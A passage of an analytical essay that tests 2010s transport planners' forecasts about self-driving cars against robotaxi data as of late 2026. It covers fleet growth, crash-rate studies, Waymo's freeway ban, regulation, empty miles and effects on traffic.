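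Road forecasters do better mainly because they start from existing traffic and usually look only a few years ahead, to when a road opens. When no self-driving cars are on sale, a forecaster has no such starting point and can be wrong by a factor of thousands. The Florida study forecast that 18.5 per cent of the fleet would be self-driving by 2030, which is 50 million vehicles, compared with about 4,000 now.

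An error of that size need not ruin a traffic forecast, however. Most of the mid-2010s model runs for Atlanta, San Francisco and Seattle added 5 to 20 per cent to vehicle miles travelled. A planner who wrongly assumed that all of this would happen by 2025 would have overestimated traffic by that much, which is about the usual error in road forecasts. The mistake would have been worse in one respect, because errors on separate roads partly cancel out across a region, while a wrong assumption about the cars skews the forecasts for every road in the same direction. For 2025, an agency that ignored self-driving cars had a better traffic forecast than one that included them.

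### Are the cautious forecasts now too slow?

If Waymo meets its targets, today's cautious forecasts could prove too slow. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) first reported that the company intends to use part of a $5 billion loan to expand from 4,000 cars to 20,000 by the end of 2027. Stumpf adds an interim goal of 8,000 by the end of 2026. The whole loan comes to more than $300,000 for each extra car, so a lack of money for vehicles probably won't limit the expansion. But reaching 8,000 would mean adding about 400 cars a week for the ten weeks after the report. Herger's figures put the fleet at 3,800 or more as early as September, which suggests that it has recently grown much more slowly than that.

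Companies' recent plans have been more accurate than those of 2015, but they can still be too ambitious. In February, Waymo hoped to enter more than 20 additional cities during 2026, and by October it had entered about 9. If it adds the same share of its planned cars, about 45 per cent, it will have about 11,000 cars at the end of 2027, still nearly three times as many as now.

Pony.ai is doing better. It had 1,975 robotaxis at the end of June, according to the trade news service AutoTechInsight (2026), and added 793 in the next three months. It has since raised its goal for the year from 3,000 to 3,500, and needs 732 more to reach it. Its managers were forecasting how many cars they would order and put on the road, which is much easier to predict than when a technology will start to work.

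Rides have grown more slowly than the talk of quintupling suggests. Waymo went from 400,000 rides a week in February to about 500,000 in October, a rate of roughly 40 per cent a year. In California, rides in September were 50 per cent higher than in September 2025. But third-quarter rides there were 3 per cent lower than in the second quarter, partly because the company had stopped using freeways for more than two months until the end of July. It paused freeway rides again in November.

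We can test Litman's 2026 table against these rates. He expects self-driving cars to do 1 to 4 per cent of American driving in the 2030s. If each robotaxi drove 53,000 miles a year, 1 per cent would take about 510,000 of them and 4 per cent about 2 million. The table below shows what share of all driving Waymo's cars would do at the end of 2039 if the fleet grew steadily from each of two starting points.

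| Starting point | Growing 40% a year | Growing 50% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 cars in October 2026 | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| 20,000 cars at the end of 2027 | 2.2% | 5.1% |

Only one of the four results is above Litman's range and one is below it, so his forecast for the 2030s is not obviously too slow, even if Waymo meets its 2027 target. It would be far too slow if Waymo's fleet kept quadrupling every year, because robotaxis would pass 4 per cent in 2031. Few companies grow that fast for long, but other robotaxi operators and any private self-driving cars would add to Waymo's total.

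Litman's forecasts have already proved too cautious about robotaxis. In 2020 he thought shared self-driving cars might be widely available by the 2030s, and that some benefits for people who cannot drive might begin in the 2030s or 2040s. By 2026 anyone in the operating areas of about 15 US cities could order a robotaxi. His forecasts focus on Level 5 automation and private buyers, and they had no separate date for a good service in part of a city.

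Local forecasts may go out of date before national ones. Robotaxis already do about 0.13 per cent of the Bay Area's driving, roughly 16 times their national share. If the Bay Area share grew by 50 per cent a year, it would reach 10 per cent in about 2037, with some 93,000 robotaxis. At 40 per cent a year, it would take until about 2039. In Horizon's most pessimistic future for the technology, only 10 per cent of cars drove themselves in 2050.

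## Did planners expect the right obstacles?

Planners gave many reasons why self-driving cars might be slow to arrive. In 2017 the Central Transportation Planning Staff in Boston listed legal liability, privacy, hacking, computer failures and extreme conditions among the open questions. The table lists six obstacles from planning documents of 2015 to 2020, with a short verdict on each as it applies to robotaxis.

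| Obstacle | Did it hold robotaxis back? |
|---|---|
| Roadside equipment and connected vehicles | No |
| Dedicated lanes | No |
| Liability law | Hardly in the US, but it did in Britain |
| Public acceptance | Mainly after serious crashes |
| Sensor cost | Only a little |
| Mixed traffic | Yes, above all at roadworks and emergency scenes |

### Lanes, law, price and public opinion

No major robotaxi service has waited for dedicated lanes. Litman still argues for them in 2026, but only to relieve congestion and cut pollution. He thinks those benefits will require platooning, where cars travel close together at high speed. A region without dedicated lanes may wait longer for those benefits, but it will not wait longer for the cars, a difference that someone skimming a regional plan could easily miss.

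The Boston staff asked who would be liable in an accident. For robotaxis, the answer turned out to be fairly simple, because one company owns the car, runs the service and supplies the driving software. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018, Uber settled with her family within two weeks. Liability would be harder to settle for a privately owned car whose owner was asleep in the back, but no such car is on sale. In Britain, however, ministers wanted a law establishing who is responsible for the driving before they allowed general use. Parliament passed it in 2024, and the target for putting it fully into effect is 2027.

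The price of sensors matters less to a taxi company than to a private buyer because a taxi covers far more miles. The Boston staff expected the technology to add roughly 35 per cent to the price of a car, or $14,000 on a $40,000 model. Over five years, that would cost a private owner driving 10,000 miles a year 28 cents a mile. For a robotaxi driving 53,000 miles a year, it would cost about 5 cents a mile. Even $100,000 of equipment would cost the robotaxi only 38 cents a mile.

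Public fear of self-driving cars was more of an obstacle when it influenced the officials who issue permits than when it deterred passengers. After the Uber crash, the American motoring organisation AAA found that 73 per cent of drivers would be too afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car, up from 63 per cent a few months earlier. But a company with a few thousand cars needs only a small minority of people to be willing to ride.

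### The radios that robotaxis did not need

Connected vehicles are the clearest case of planners preparing for the wrong thing. A connected vehicle exchanges short radio messages with other vehicles or with roadside equipment. A car can broadcast that it is braking hard, and a traffic signal can broadcast when it will turn red. The vehicle may well have a human driver, who receives these messages as warnings.

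American officials tended to treat vehicle connectivity and automation as one subject. The Boston staff wrote that the two technologies would work together in highly automated cars. Federal highway officials gave regional agencies a handbook to help them prepare for both, but it was about connected vehicles.

Governments also paid for equipment. In September 2015 the US Department of Transportation chose New York City, Tampa and Wyoming for pilot projects worth about $45 million in total. New York fitted radios to about 3,000 vehicles. Wyoming installed them along 402 miles of Interstate 80 to warn truck drivers of high winds, ice and closures. The association of state highway officials then challenged every state to have about 20 traffic signals broadcasting by 2020. Several of the regional agencies that had policies on self-driving cars in 2019 also wanted communications networks.

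Car-to-car radios help only when both cars have one. If 10 per cent of cars are equipped, and they are spread evenly, both cars have a radio in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent of encounters. At 50 per cent, both have one in a quarter of encounters. Early buyers therefore pay for something that rarely works, and carmakers have little reason to fit it unless all of them must. The federal road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), proposed such a requirement in December 2016 but never finalised it, and withdrew the proposal in 2023. The Boston staff had warned that adoption depended on this rule, but they also reprinted a federal path to high levels of deployment by 2040.

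Vehicles then lost most of their radio band. The Federal Communications Commission, which allocates radio frequencies in the US, had reserved 75 megahertz for transport messages in 1999. In November 2020 it voted to give 45 of those to Wi-Fi and similar uses, on the grounds that transport had barely used them in two decades. It kept the other 30 for vehicles, but under a newer standard that the existing radios could not use. State highway officials and an industry group sued, and a federal appeals court ruled against them in 2022. Agencies that had installed the older radios had to replace them or switch them off.

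Robotaxi companies hardly needed links between cars or to the roadside. A car that relies on its own cameras, radar and laser sensors gets their full benefit from the first day, whatever equipment other cars have, and Waymo's cars need no roadside radios in any of the cities where they drive. The Metropolitan Transportation Commission anticipated this in a June 2018 paper. Its Bay Area staff wrote that companies were generally building cars to work without such links, and that "connected" and "autonomous" could even "be interpreted as antonyms", though they added that links would improve the cars' performance. The paper gave planners good reason to keep the budgets for connected and autonomous vehicles separate.

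The mistake cost little by the standards of transport spending, at least for the three federal pilots, and Wyoming's warnings also helped human truck drivers. The one remaining argument for connecting cars to roads is that messages announcing lane closures might have helped Waymo, which stopped using freeways in 2026 because its cars did not recognise closed lanes. But robotaxis already have a mobile data link to their remote staff, so a highway department could publish its closures online without installing roadside radios.

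### Two crashes that ended programmes

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) write in *Rise of the machines* that two notorious crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down two companies' programmes. They wrote the study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which car insurers fund.

The Uber crash happened on the night of 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, as Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crossing. Federal investigators found that the car's sensors had detected her more than five seconds before the impact. The software repeatedly reclassified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and each time it discarded its record of her earlier movements. Its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. They had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking and were relying on the safety driver, who was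 looking at her phone. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests in the state eight days later.

Cruise lost its permits over what its car did after a collision. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car with nobody in it. The Cruise car braked but struck her, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. A Level 4 car, unlike a Level 3 one, can come to a safe stop without help, and here that manoeuvre did some of the harm. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits and said that Cruise had misrepresented the safety of its cars. Cruise later accepted a federal order for failing to report the crash fully.

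Neither programme ended immediately after its crash. Uber was testing again by the end of 2018 and gave up its self-driving unit two years later. General Motors kept funding Cruise for another 14 months. But both companies lost time while their costs continued. By the time General Motors stopped, it had spent more than $10 billion, and it said that building up the business would take too much more time and money.

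A crash doesn't always have this effect. In 2026 federal investigators opened a case after a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries, but Waymo kept operating. The crashes differed in severity and in how much regulators trusted the company involved.

### How safe are the cars, and how does anyone know?

A company can't easily prove that its cars are safe until they have driven a great many miles, because people rarely crash. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND worked out that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it killed no more people per mile than human drivers do. A hundred test cars running day and night at 25 miles an hour would take more than 12 years to cover that distance.

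Waymo's cars drove 50 million miles without a driver in Teoh and colleagues' study, which is too few to show much about deaths. Human drivers were in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles on the city streets studied, or 0.022 per million miles. At that rate, an average human driver would have had about 1.1 fatal crashes over Waymo's 50 million miles. Waymo had none, but an average human driver would also have had none about one time in three.

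The evidence on less serious crashes is much better. Until June 2025 Waymo had to report nearly every collision, however minor, to the federal government, while human drivers fail to report about half of their crashes to the police. To make the two comparable, Teoh and colleagues read the accounts of 736 crashes of driverless and test cars between July 2021 and December 2024, and judged that a reasonable person might have called the police in 22 per cent of them. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars with no driver, a rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles. The rate for human drivers in the same places was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68 per cent lower (95 per cent confidence interval 60 to 75 per cent).

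Waymo's advantage over human drivers varied by city. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's own summary, reports 76 per cent fewer crashes in Phoenix, 71 per cent fewer in Los Angeles and 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 4 per cent higher, but the sample was small.

Waymo's own published comparison covers more miles and shows nearly the same reduction in injury crashes. The rates in the last column are calculated from Waymo's statement that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82 per cent.

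| | Teoh and colleagues | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2021–2024 | up to June 2026 |
| Driverless miles | 50 million | 271 million |
| Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | 0.28 | about 0.7 |
| Human drivers' injury crashes per million miles | 1.49 | about 3.8 |
| Reduction | 81% | 82% |

Both of Waymo's rates are about two and a half times those of the insurance researchers, probably because Waymo's method adds an estimate of the injuries that human drivers never report and counts less serious injuries among its own crashes. Both studies find about the same reduction, which makes it more believable. But they are not fully independent, because both use Waymo's own mileage figures and the crash reports that companies file.

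Some of the gap has little to do with better driving. Almost half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, so fewer people were aboard to be hurt. Teoh and colleagues could not compare crash rates on the same streets, because federal mileage figures cover whole urban areas and Waymo served only parts of them. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a car can do better than that average and still drive worse than a careful person.

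Planners had worried about pedestrians, cyclists and turning traffic. Waymo's cars had 61 per cent fewer side-on and angled crashes per mile than human drivers, a category that includes many collisions at junctions. They had one crash with a pedestrian and three with cyclists, too few to tell whether they are better or worse than human drivers at avoiding such crashes.

The evidence covers only Waymo, because no national rule requires robotaxi operators to report their mileage and no other company publishes enough of it for this kind of comparison. A city expecting cars from Tesla or another company can't assume the same results.

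### Cones, hand signals and the freeway ban

Both comparisons also leave out freeways. Waymo did not run driverless cars on freeways in the years that Teoh and colleagues studied, and its own comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets. Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in 2025, and the worst trouble of 2026 happened on freeways.

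In May 2026 Waymo stopped using freeways after its cars had driven into closed construction zones. There had been at least 13 such cases by the time it issued a recall in June (in this case a formal notice and a software update), according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026). The cars returned to freeways at the end of July. On 5 November three cars entered a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, and the next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic.

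The DMV added a ban on freeway driving to Waymo's permit on 11 November, calling the operation an "imminent hazard" because workers and equipment are present in the closed lanes (Associated Press, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Waymo said that the Route 101 cases involved no injuries or collisions. It then paused freeway rides everywhere else as well, after offering them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The state will lift the ban once Waymo shows that it has fixed the fault. At the end of November Waymo issued two recalls of all 4,488 of its cars, one for entering closed freeway lanes and the other for failing to stay stopped when police signalled by hand (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

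Human drivers also enter closed lanes, and without a count of how often they do, nobody can tell from 13 cases whether Waymo is worse. The regulator's reason to act was that the same fault came back three months after Waymo had returned to the freeways with a fix.

Cones and hand signals are hard for a self-driving car because they override the usual rules, even on roads the car normally handles well. A map may show a lane as open when a crew has just closed it, and a police officer can wave a car through a red light. Emergency scenes pose a similar problem, because police and fire crews close lanes and direct traffic at short notice.

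The Boston staff expected computers to struggle in mixed traffic, but they named work zones as one of the hazardous places where the technology could make driving safer.

### Remote staff, new cities and money

Hubbard reports that Waymo's cars in California stopped for help from remote staff 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026, or about 4 times per 100 rides and once every 206 miles. Both stops and miles driven grew from the previous quarter, but the rate per mile stayed the same.

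Remote assistance probably costs less than it sounds. The California total is about 1,760 stops a day, and if each took three minutes, 11 people working eight-hour shifts could handle them. At the same rate, a national fleet of 20,000 cars would need about 90 shifts a day. Remote assistance is vulnerable when many cars need help at once. When a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars sent staff so many confirmation requests that some cars stood waiting in the road, and the company suspended service.

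Waymo needs more than permission to enter a new city. It goes through several steps, including trials on closed courses and phased testing on public roads, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). In August 2026 California's Public Utilities Commission, which licenses passenger services, approved an expansion of Waymo's reporting area from 5 counties to 18, but Waymo said it would extend the service gradually. Weather has probably also affected which cities came first. Waymo's five longest-running areas, Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, all have mild winters, and Litman had listed heavy rain and snow among the unsolved problems.

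More companies dropped out for financial reasons than because of any rule. In 2018, more than 50 companies held California permits to test self-driving cars. Few of them now carry paying passengers in driverless cars anywhere, and Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI though no crash had forced them to. The companies that stayed had owners who could pay for years of losses.

The supply of cars has been a smaller and later problem. Waymo built its fleet from an electric car that Jaguar has since dropped, and chose a Chinese manufacturer, Zeekr, for the successor. In 2024 the US raised its tariff on Chinese electric cars to 100 per cent. A company can work around these problems when it runs a few hundred robotaxis, but it needs a reliable manufacturer to reach 20,000.

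### Why one solved problem exposed another

Many of these obstacles were invisible while the fleets were small. Suppose a particular layout of cones on a freeway ramp confuses the car once every 10 million miles. In 2020 Waymo drove about 74,000 driverless miles in Phoenix, and at that pace it would have met this layout about once every 135 years. In 2024 it drove about 39 million miles and would have met it about four times. At its late-2026 pace of about 212 million miles a year, Waymo would meet the layout nearly twice a month, and someone would often film what happened.

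Because the cars did well, they were also sent to harder places. Their good record on city streets was the argument for letting them on to freeways, where mistakes happen at higher speed and crews close lanes overnight. As Waymo expanded into more cities, it had to deal with each one's police and fire departments, and capital and factories mattered more than they had in the suburbs of Phoenix.

A planner in 2017 could have listed most of these obstacles but not their order or how long each would take to overcome. When a company removes the obstacle holding it back, it meets the next one, which adds its own delay. Forecasters who asked only when the software would be good enough were estimating the timing of just one obstacle. These successive delays may explain some of the gap between Waymo's first driverless rides for the public, in 2020, and the rapid growth that began about four years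 later.

### Who decides, the state or the city?

In the US, the federal government regulates how vehicles are built and oversees recalls. States decide whether a car may drive itself on their roads. Cities control kerbs, parking and the layout of local streets, but usually nothing else that directly affects a robotaxi company.

The House of Representatives passed a bill in September 2017 that would have stopped states from setting their own performance standards for self-driving cars, but the Senate never passed it. The Boston staff noted that 21 states and Washington DC had their own laws by then. Companies have had to deal with each state separately since.

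The sharpest dispute was in San Francisco, where the state's Public Utilities Commission voted in August 2023 to let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides at all hours throughout the city. City officials had objected, and the fire chief had complained that robotaxis had gotten in her crews' way dozens of times. The city challenged the decision in court that December. A state senator then proposed a bill to let cities regulate the cars, but withdrew it in 2024.

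Companies have a reasonable case against city rules, because a robotaxi can cross several city boundaries in one trip and a metropolitan area may contain dozens of councils. State control is not always lax, since California banned Waymo from its freeways six days after the cars entered the closure on Route 101. But city staff are usually the first to see a problem. In 2023, San Francisco's firefighters were already describing how robotaxis interfered at emergency scenes. The state would find such warnings harder to ignore if cities had a formal way to report them and the state had a deadline to answer.

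Regional planning agencies have even less power than cities. The Metropolitan Transportation Commission, for instance, proposed in 2018 that companies report how fairly they serve different neighbourhoods, but it had no power to require this. The state regulator now collects Waymo's trip counts for each census tract, an area of a few thousand people, but it blacks out the numbers before publishing the data, so planners still cannot tell from the published version which neighbourhoods get the rides.

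## Did planners foresee who would run the cars and what they would do to traffic?

Planners also made undated predictions about which businesses would run self-driving cars first and how the cars would affect traffic, parking and public transport. Their predictions about businesses were more accurate than their predictions about dates. Most of their predictions about effects are still untested because the fleets are too small. The exception is empty miles, which already make up a larger share of robotaxis' driving in California than the Bay Area's models assumed.

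### Which uses came first

The Metropolitan Transportation Commission set out the order it expected in its June 2018 paper.

| Use | What Bay Area staff expected | Late 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company fleets selling rides | Early, in areas of moderate and high density | The main use, though it began in suburbs | Mostly right |
| Local deliveries | Possibly early | Few on American roads, thousands of vans in China | Mixed |
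| Long-distance trucks | Later, with more regulatory trouble | A small number, mainly in Texas | Right so far |
| Public transport | Slow, apart from small shuttles | Slow, and the shuttles stayed small | Mostly right |
| Privately owned cars | Last | None on sale | Right so far |

Staff correctly predicted that companies would run the cars in fleets, reasoning that a busy fleet car would soon earn back the cost of its expensive equipment. They also pointed out that Uber and Lyft had already shown how many people would pay for such rides.

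Planners were less accurate about where the services would start. They expected robotaxis to become common first in dense areas, where trips are short and passengers are close together. They overlooked how much easier it is to drive in the suburbs of Phoenix, where the streets are wide and the weather is dry. Waymo opened there and moved to dense cities later. Demand then followed the pattern planners had described. *Examining the determinants of robotaxi demand in San Francisco*, a study of trips between September 2023 and August 2024, found more of them in walkable neighbourhoods with many jobs and a mix of land uses.

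The Philadelphia planners did worse. They had seen the strongest business cases in freight between depots, delivery robots and shuttles, but Nuro, a company that started out building small delivery vehicles, now appears in California's reports on passenger services. The planners' view looks better in China, where manufacturers such as Neolix had put thousands of driverless delivery vans on the roads by 2025.

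Driverless trucks have been adopted slowly. California long kept those over 10,000 pounds off its roads, which is probably one reason the first services began in Texas. Aurora started hauling freight between Dallas and Houston with nobody in the driver's seat in the spring of 2025, but within weeks it put an observer back in the seat at the truck manufacturer's request. Litman still thinks trucks and long-haul buses suit the technology well, because their routes are predictable and their drivers are expensive. He expects self-driving versions to become common in the 2030s and 2040s.

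Public transport agencies held back from adopting self-driving vehicles because they replace vehicles infrequently, worry about drivers' jobs and avoid risk, as the Bay Area staff had said. The staff also saw early opportunities for small shuttles to take people to stations. Agencies ran trials, including one on Treasure Island by the San Francisco County Transportation Authority, but few grew into regular services. Local Motors, which made a shuttle called Olli, closed in 2022, and the French shuttle maker Navya entered insolvency proceedings a year later.

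Tesla could still make the distinction between fleets and private cars less clear. Elon Musk said in July 2025 that the company would begin adding customers' cars to its robotaxi network the following year. But *To Own or Not to Own?* (2026), a study of people who might rent out their own self-driving cars, cites an October 2026 report that Tesla had postponed unsupervised driving until the second quarter of 2027, and would then allow it only inside its robotaxi zones. If that happens, some private cars would operate at Level 4 within the company's zones, whereas planners had Level 5 cars in mind.

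### How much of the driving is empty

The best measurements of empty miles come from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which requires robotaxi companies to report their mileage every quarter. The companies divide it into miles driven while waiting for a request or moving to a better place to wait, miles driven to a pick-up, and miles driven with a passenger. The first two categories are empty miles.

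This evidence is narrow. The CPUC's *AV Program Quarterly Reporting* page shows that Waymo has been the only company reporting on full commercial service since September 2024. Waymo claims that parts of its reports are confidential, and the commission posts the company's redacted versions while it reviews those claims. Tesla doesn't file reports. It carries passengers in California under the same sort of permit as a limousine company, according to Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo* (2026), and a CPUC official said it was "not operating an autonomous vehicle service" in the state. Waymo's monthly totals for trips, passengers and miles are public, though, and researchers have made good use of them.

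Abdelhalim (2026), in *Millions of Trips, "Waymo" Empty Miles*, added up the filings from August 2023 to December 2025. Waymo's cars drove 86.3 million miles in California on 13.8 million trips, with a passenger aboard for 53.6 per cent of the distance. That share was 36 per cent in the first month, rose as the service grew, and levelled off at 55 to 57 per cent from the middle of 2025.

In the third quarter of 2026, 47.9 per cent of Waymo's Californian miles were empty, up from 41.1 per cent the quarter before. The mileage figures below are calculated from Hubbard's totals and percentages.

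| | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total miles | 28.2 million | 33.3 million |
| Miles with a passenger | 16.6 million | 17.3 million |
| Empty miles | 11.6 million | 16.0 million |
| Rides | 4.2 million | 4.1 million |
| Empty miles per ride | 2.8 | 3.9 |

Waymo drove about 5 million more miles than in the previous quarter, and roughly six in seven of those extra miles were empty. Miles with no ride assigned rose by 50 per cent, so longer drives to pick-ups cannot be the main reason for the increase in empty miles.

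Hubbard suggests three possible causes, which could all be true at once. Waymo may have added cars faster than it gained customers, since rides were weak in July and August. It may have sent cars into areas where it was preparing to open. And it may have distributed its cars poorly while freeway service was returning.

The timing is slight evidence against the last two explanations. Waymo had also stayed off freeways for part of the second quarter, when the empty share was much lower. The CPUC (2026) approved the larger service area only on 14 August, halfway through the third quarter, though Waymo could have begun preparing earlier. The monthly figures are a better test. Weekly rides rose by about 24 per cent in September, so if the empty share fell sharply that month, weak summer demand is the most likely explanation.

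A company may have good reason to run more cars than it needs to carry its passengers, because more waiting cars mean shorter waits. The Bay Area staff foresaw this in 2018, when they warned that rival services could add traffic by competing to arrive fastest. A single company can have the same incentive if it competes with Uber, Lyft and people's own cars.

Electric robotaxis also have to drive empty to depots to recharge. *Stay, Reposition, or Recharge* (2026) studies how a fleet should choose between waiting in place, moving and charging. Better choices could cut some of the empty miles, but the cars would still have to drive to chargers.

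### Empty miles in the models and in ordinary taxis

In the Horizon models, empty cars did about 29 per cent of all driving in the two futures with many self-driving cars. At that share, a ride of 4.25 miles, Waymo's average in the third quarter, would mean 4.25 × 0.29 ÷ 0.71 = 1.7 empty miles. Waymo's cars drove 3.9 empty miles per ride, more than twice as many.

The comparison is unfair to the models in one way, because they described 2050, with self-driving cars everywhere, and a large fleet should usually have a car near the next passenger. Abdelhalim's figures partly support this. As Waymo grew, drives to pick-ups took a shrinking share of the mileage, and the average wait between trips fell to about 18 minutes by the end of 2025, compared with 28.6 over the whole period. But the share of miles spent waiting and repositioning showed no trend. Growth alone may therefore not bring the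 empty share down to 29 per cent, and a planner using that figure today should also test 40 or 45 per cent.

Abdelhalim cites a 2019 study that put the empty share for human-driven Uber and Lyft cars above 40 per cent, about the same as Waymo's in its best recent quarter. Uber drivers commute to and from work, robotaxis return to depots, and both wait for requests. So replacing the driver with a computer has not yet reduced empty driving. The transport writer David Zipper told Streetsblog California (2026) that "the presence of empty robotaxis does thicken traffic". Robotaxis also work in places that were already congested, according to the same article.

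### Do robotaxi rides add traffic?

Forecasts of extra travel overlap, but their ranges are very wide. The Bay Area's experts expected 5 to 40 per cent more vehicle miles. In Litman's 2026 edition, the forecast is an increase of 10 to 30 per cent under current policies, with more driving in suburbs and rural areas and less in cities. A 2021 review by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, cites an estimate of 2 to 47 per cent more household travel if everyone switched to a privately owned self-driving car.

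The review also describes an analysis by three US national laboratories of a country in which every vehicle drives itself. Energy use would rise by 29 per cent if people owned the cars and by 5 per cent if fleets did, partly because travel would grow less with fleets. By that reasoning, it is good for traffic that fleets arrived first, at least until private self-driving cars follow.

A ride's effect on traffic depends on what the passenger would have done without it. A 4.25-mile ride now involves about 8.2 miles of driving, including the miles without a passenger. The table assumes that Uber drivers have no passenger for 40 per cent of their miles, and it leaves out driving to look for parking.

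| What the passenger would have done | Miles driven otherwise | Miles added by the robotaxi |
|---|---|---|
| Taken an Uber or Lyft | 7.1 | 1.1 |
| Driven their own car | 4.25 | 3.9 |
| Walked, taken a bus that was running anyway, or stayed at home | 0 | 8.2 |

In a hypothetical mix where half the passengers would otherwise have taken an Uber, a quarter would have driven and a quarter would have done something in the last row, each ride would add about 3.6 miles of traffic. Nobody seems to have published a survey that asks robotaxi passengers what they would have done instead. The National Center for Sustainable Transportation's *Scaling Shared Autonomous Vehicle Services* describes a University of California, Davis project that will study how people expect to use the cars, including where the cars would complement existing services. *From Trial to Deployment* (2025) surveyed travellers in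 Wuhan, where Baidu's robotaxis are part of daily life, about their attitudes to the service. Its surveyors had trouble getting answers from ride-hailing drivers, who saw the cars as direct competitors.

Studies of Uber and Lyft are the next best evidence, because the San Francisco demand study found that similar factors explain the use of robotaxis and ride-hailing. *Just a better taxi?* drew on interviews with 380 ride-hailing passengers in San Francisco in the spring of 2014 and found that at least half of the trips replaced something other than a taxi, including public transport and driving. The San Francisco news site 48 Hills reported that a later University of California, Davis study of the state's big cities found that more than half of rides replaced walking, cycling, carpooling or public transport, or created new vehicle miles.

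Earlier researchers had been more hopeful. *Autonomous vehicles were supposed to cut traffic*, a June 2026 article, reports that two of them later backed away from their conclusions, partly because ride-hailing was cheap enough to encourage trips people would not otherwise have made. The two researchers thought robotaxis would probably do the same.

Commercial data are mixed on whether robotaxis take passengers from Uber. *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026) reports an analysis by Gridwise, which makes an app for drivers. It found that Los Angeles drivers have worked less and earned less overall since Waymo arrived, which suggests that Waymo's passengers used to take Ubers. But *Uber Riders Who Adopted Waymo Grew Total Rideshare Trips 11.0%* (YipitData, 2026) casts doubt on that. YipitData, which sells data drawn from people's emailed receipts,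 compared 268 Uber customers who began using Waymo in late 2025 with 9,493 in the same markets who never did. Both groups cut their Uber trips by about the same amount, 13.8 and 13.2 per cent, so Uber's loss in those cities may have other causes.

People who took up Waymo took more rides in total, up from 22.8 to 25.3 in six months, while the others' rides fell from 12.9 to 11.4. Most of the Waymo rides therefore appear to have been extra ride-hailing trips, which might have replaced driving or taking a bus, or might not have been made otherwise. But someone who has started going out more is also more likely to try Waymo, and the people who took it up were already unusually heavy Uber users. YipitData describes the results as associations, not causal effects.

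### Too few cars to show up in a region's traffic

None of this can yet confirm or refute a forecast for a whole region. Even if every mile robotaxis drive in the Bay Area were new, they would add about 0.13 per cent to its traffic, while the lowest figure in the experts' range was 5 per cent.

Other changes easily hide an effect of that size, so a traffic count can't isolate the effect of a thousand or so robotaxis. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Congestion Management Program 2025* (2025), the city's population fell from 882,000 in 2019 to 828,000 in 2024, and the city lost about 45,000 jobs over the same period. The share of employed residents who regularly worked from home rose from 7 per cent in 2019 to 46 per cent in 2021, then fell to 24 per cent in 2023.

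Robotaxis are also still a small part of the taxi business. In a 2026 survey by the University of Southern California's Schaeffer Center, 5 per cent of Los Angeles residents had used one in the past year, and about 28 per cent had used ride-hailing with a driver. Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (2026) found that the same share of people nationally had ever ridden in one.

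Robotaxis' first measurable effects on traffic will probably be in city centres. Ride-hailing is a precedent, as a 2018 study attributed almost half of the growth in San Francisco's vehicle miles to it. To detect a similar effect from robotaxis, planners would need mileage by neighbourhood, which Waymo's public filings leave out.

### Shared rides

Forecasts in which self-driving cars reduce traffic nearly always depend on strangers sharing rides. The National Academies' review cites one model in which switching from driving alone to sharing rides cut vehicle miles by 30 per cent. It also gives reasons to doubt that passengers will share. They would save less by sharing if robotaxis made rides much cheaper, and Uber and Lyft suspended shared rides in March 2020 because of the pandemic.

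So far there's little sign of strangers sharing rides. Waymo's Californian trips have consistently averaged about 1.4 passengers, according to Abdelhalim, who takes this as evidence that people aren't inclined to share. That reads a bit too much into the number, because a Waymo passenger normally books the whole car. The 1.4 is the average size of a group travelling together, and we can't infer much from it about what strangers would do if the company offered them a discount for sharing.

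In a national survey by UT Austin's Center for Transportation Research, about one in four Americans felt comfortable with the idea of riding alone in a self-driving car, but only about one in six felt comfortable sharing one with strangers.

Robotaxis are far from saving road space. A Waymo car carries an average of 1.4 passengers for 52.1 per cent of its distance and is empty for the rest, so it averages 0.73 people per mile, compared with one for a commuter driving alone. To match that at its present share of empty miles, Waymo would need about 1.9 passengers per trip.

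Small buses might do better. *The Impact of Shared Autonomous Vehicles in Microtransit Systems* (2026) simulated on-demand shuttles in two parts of the Atlanta area, and the self-driving fleets drove fewer empty kilometres than the other fleets, especially when there were more vehicles. The Bay Area staff recommended this kind of service for suburbs in 2018, but real shuttle trials have had trouble lasting long enough to check the simulated results.

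### Parking

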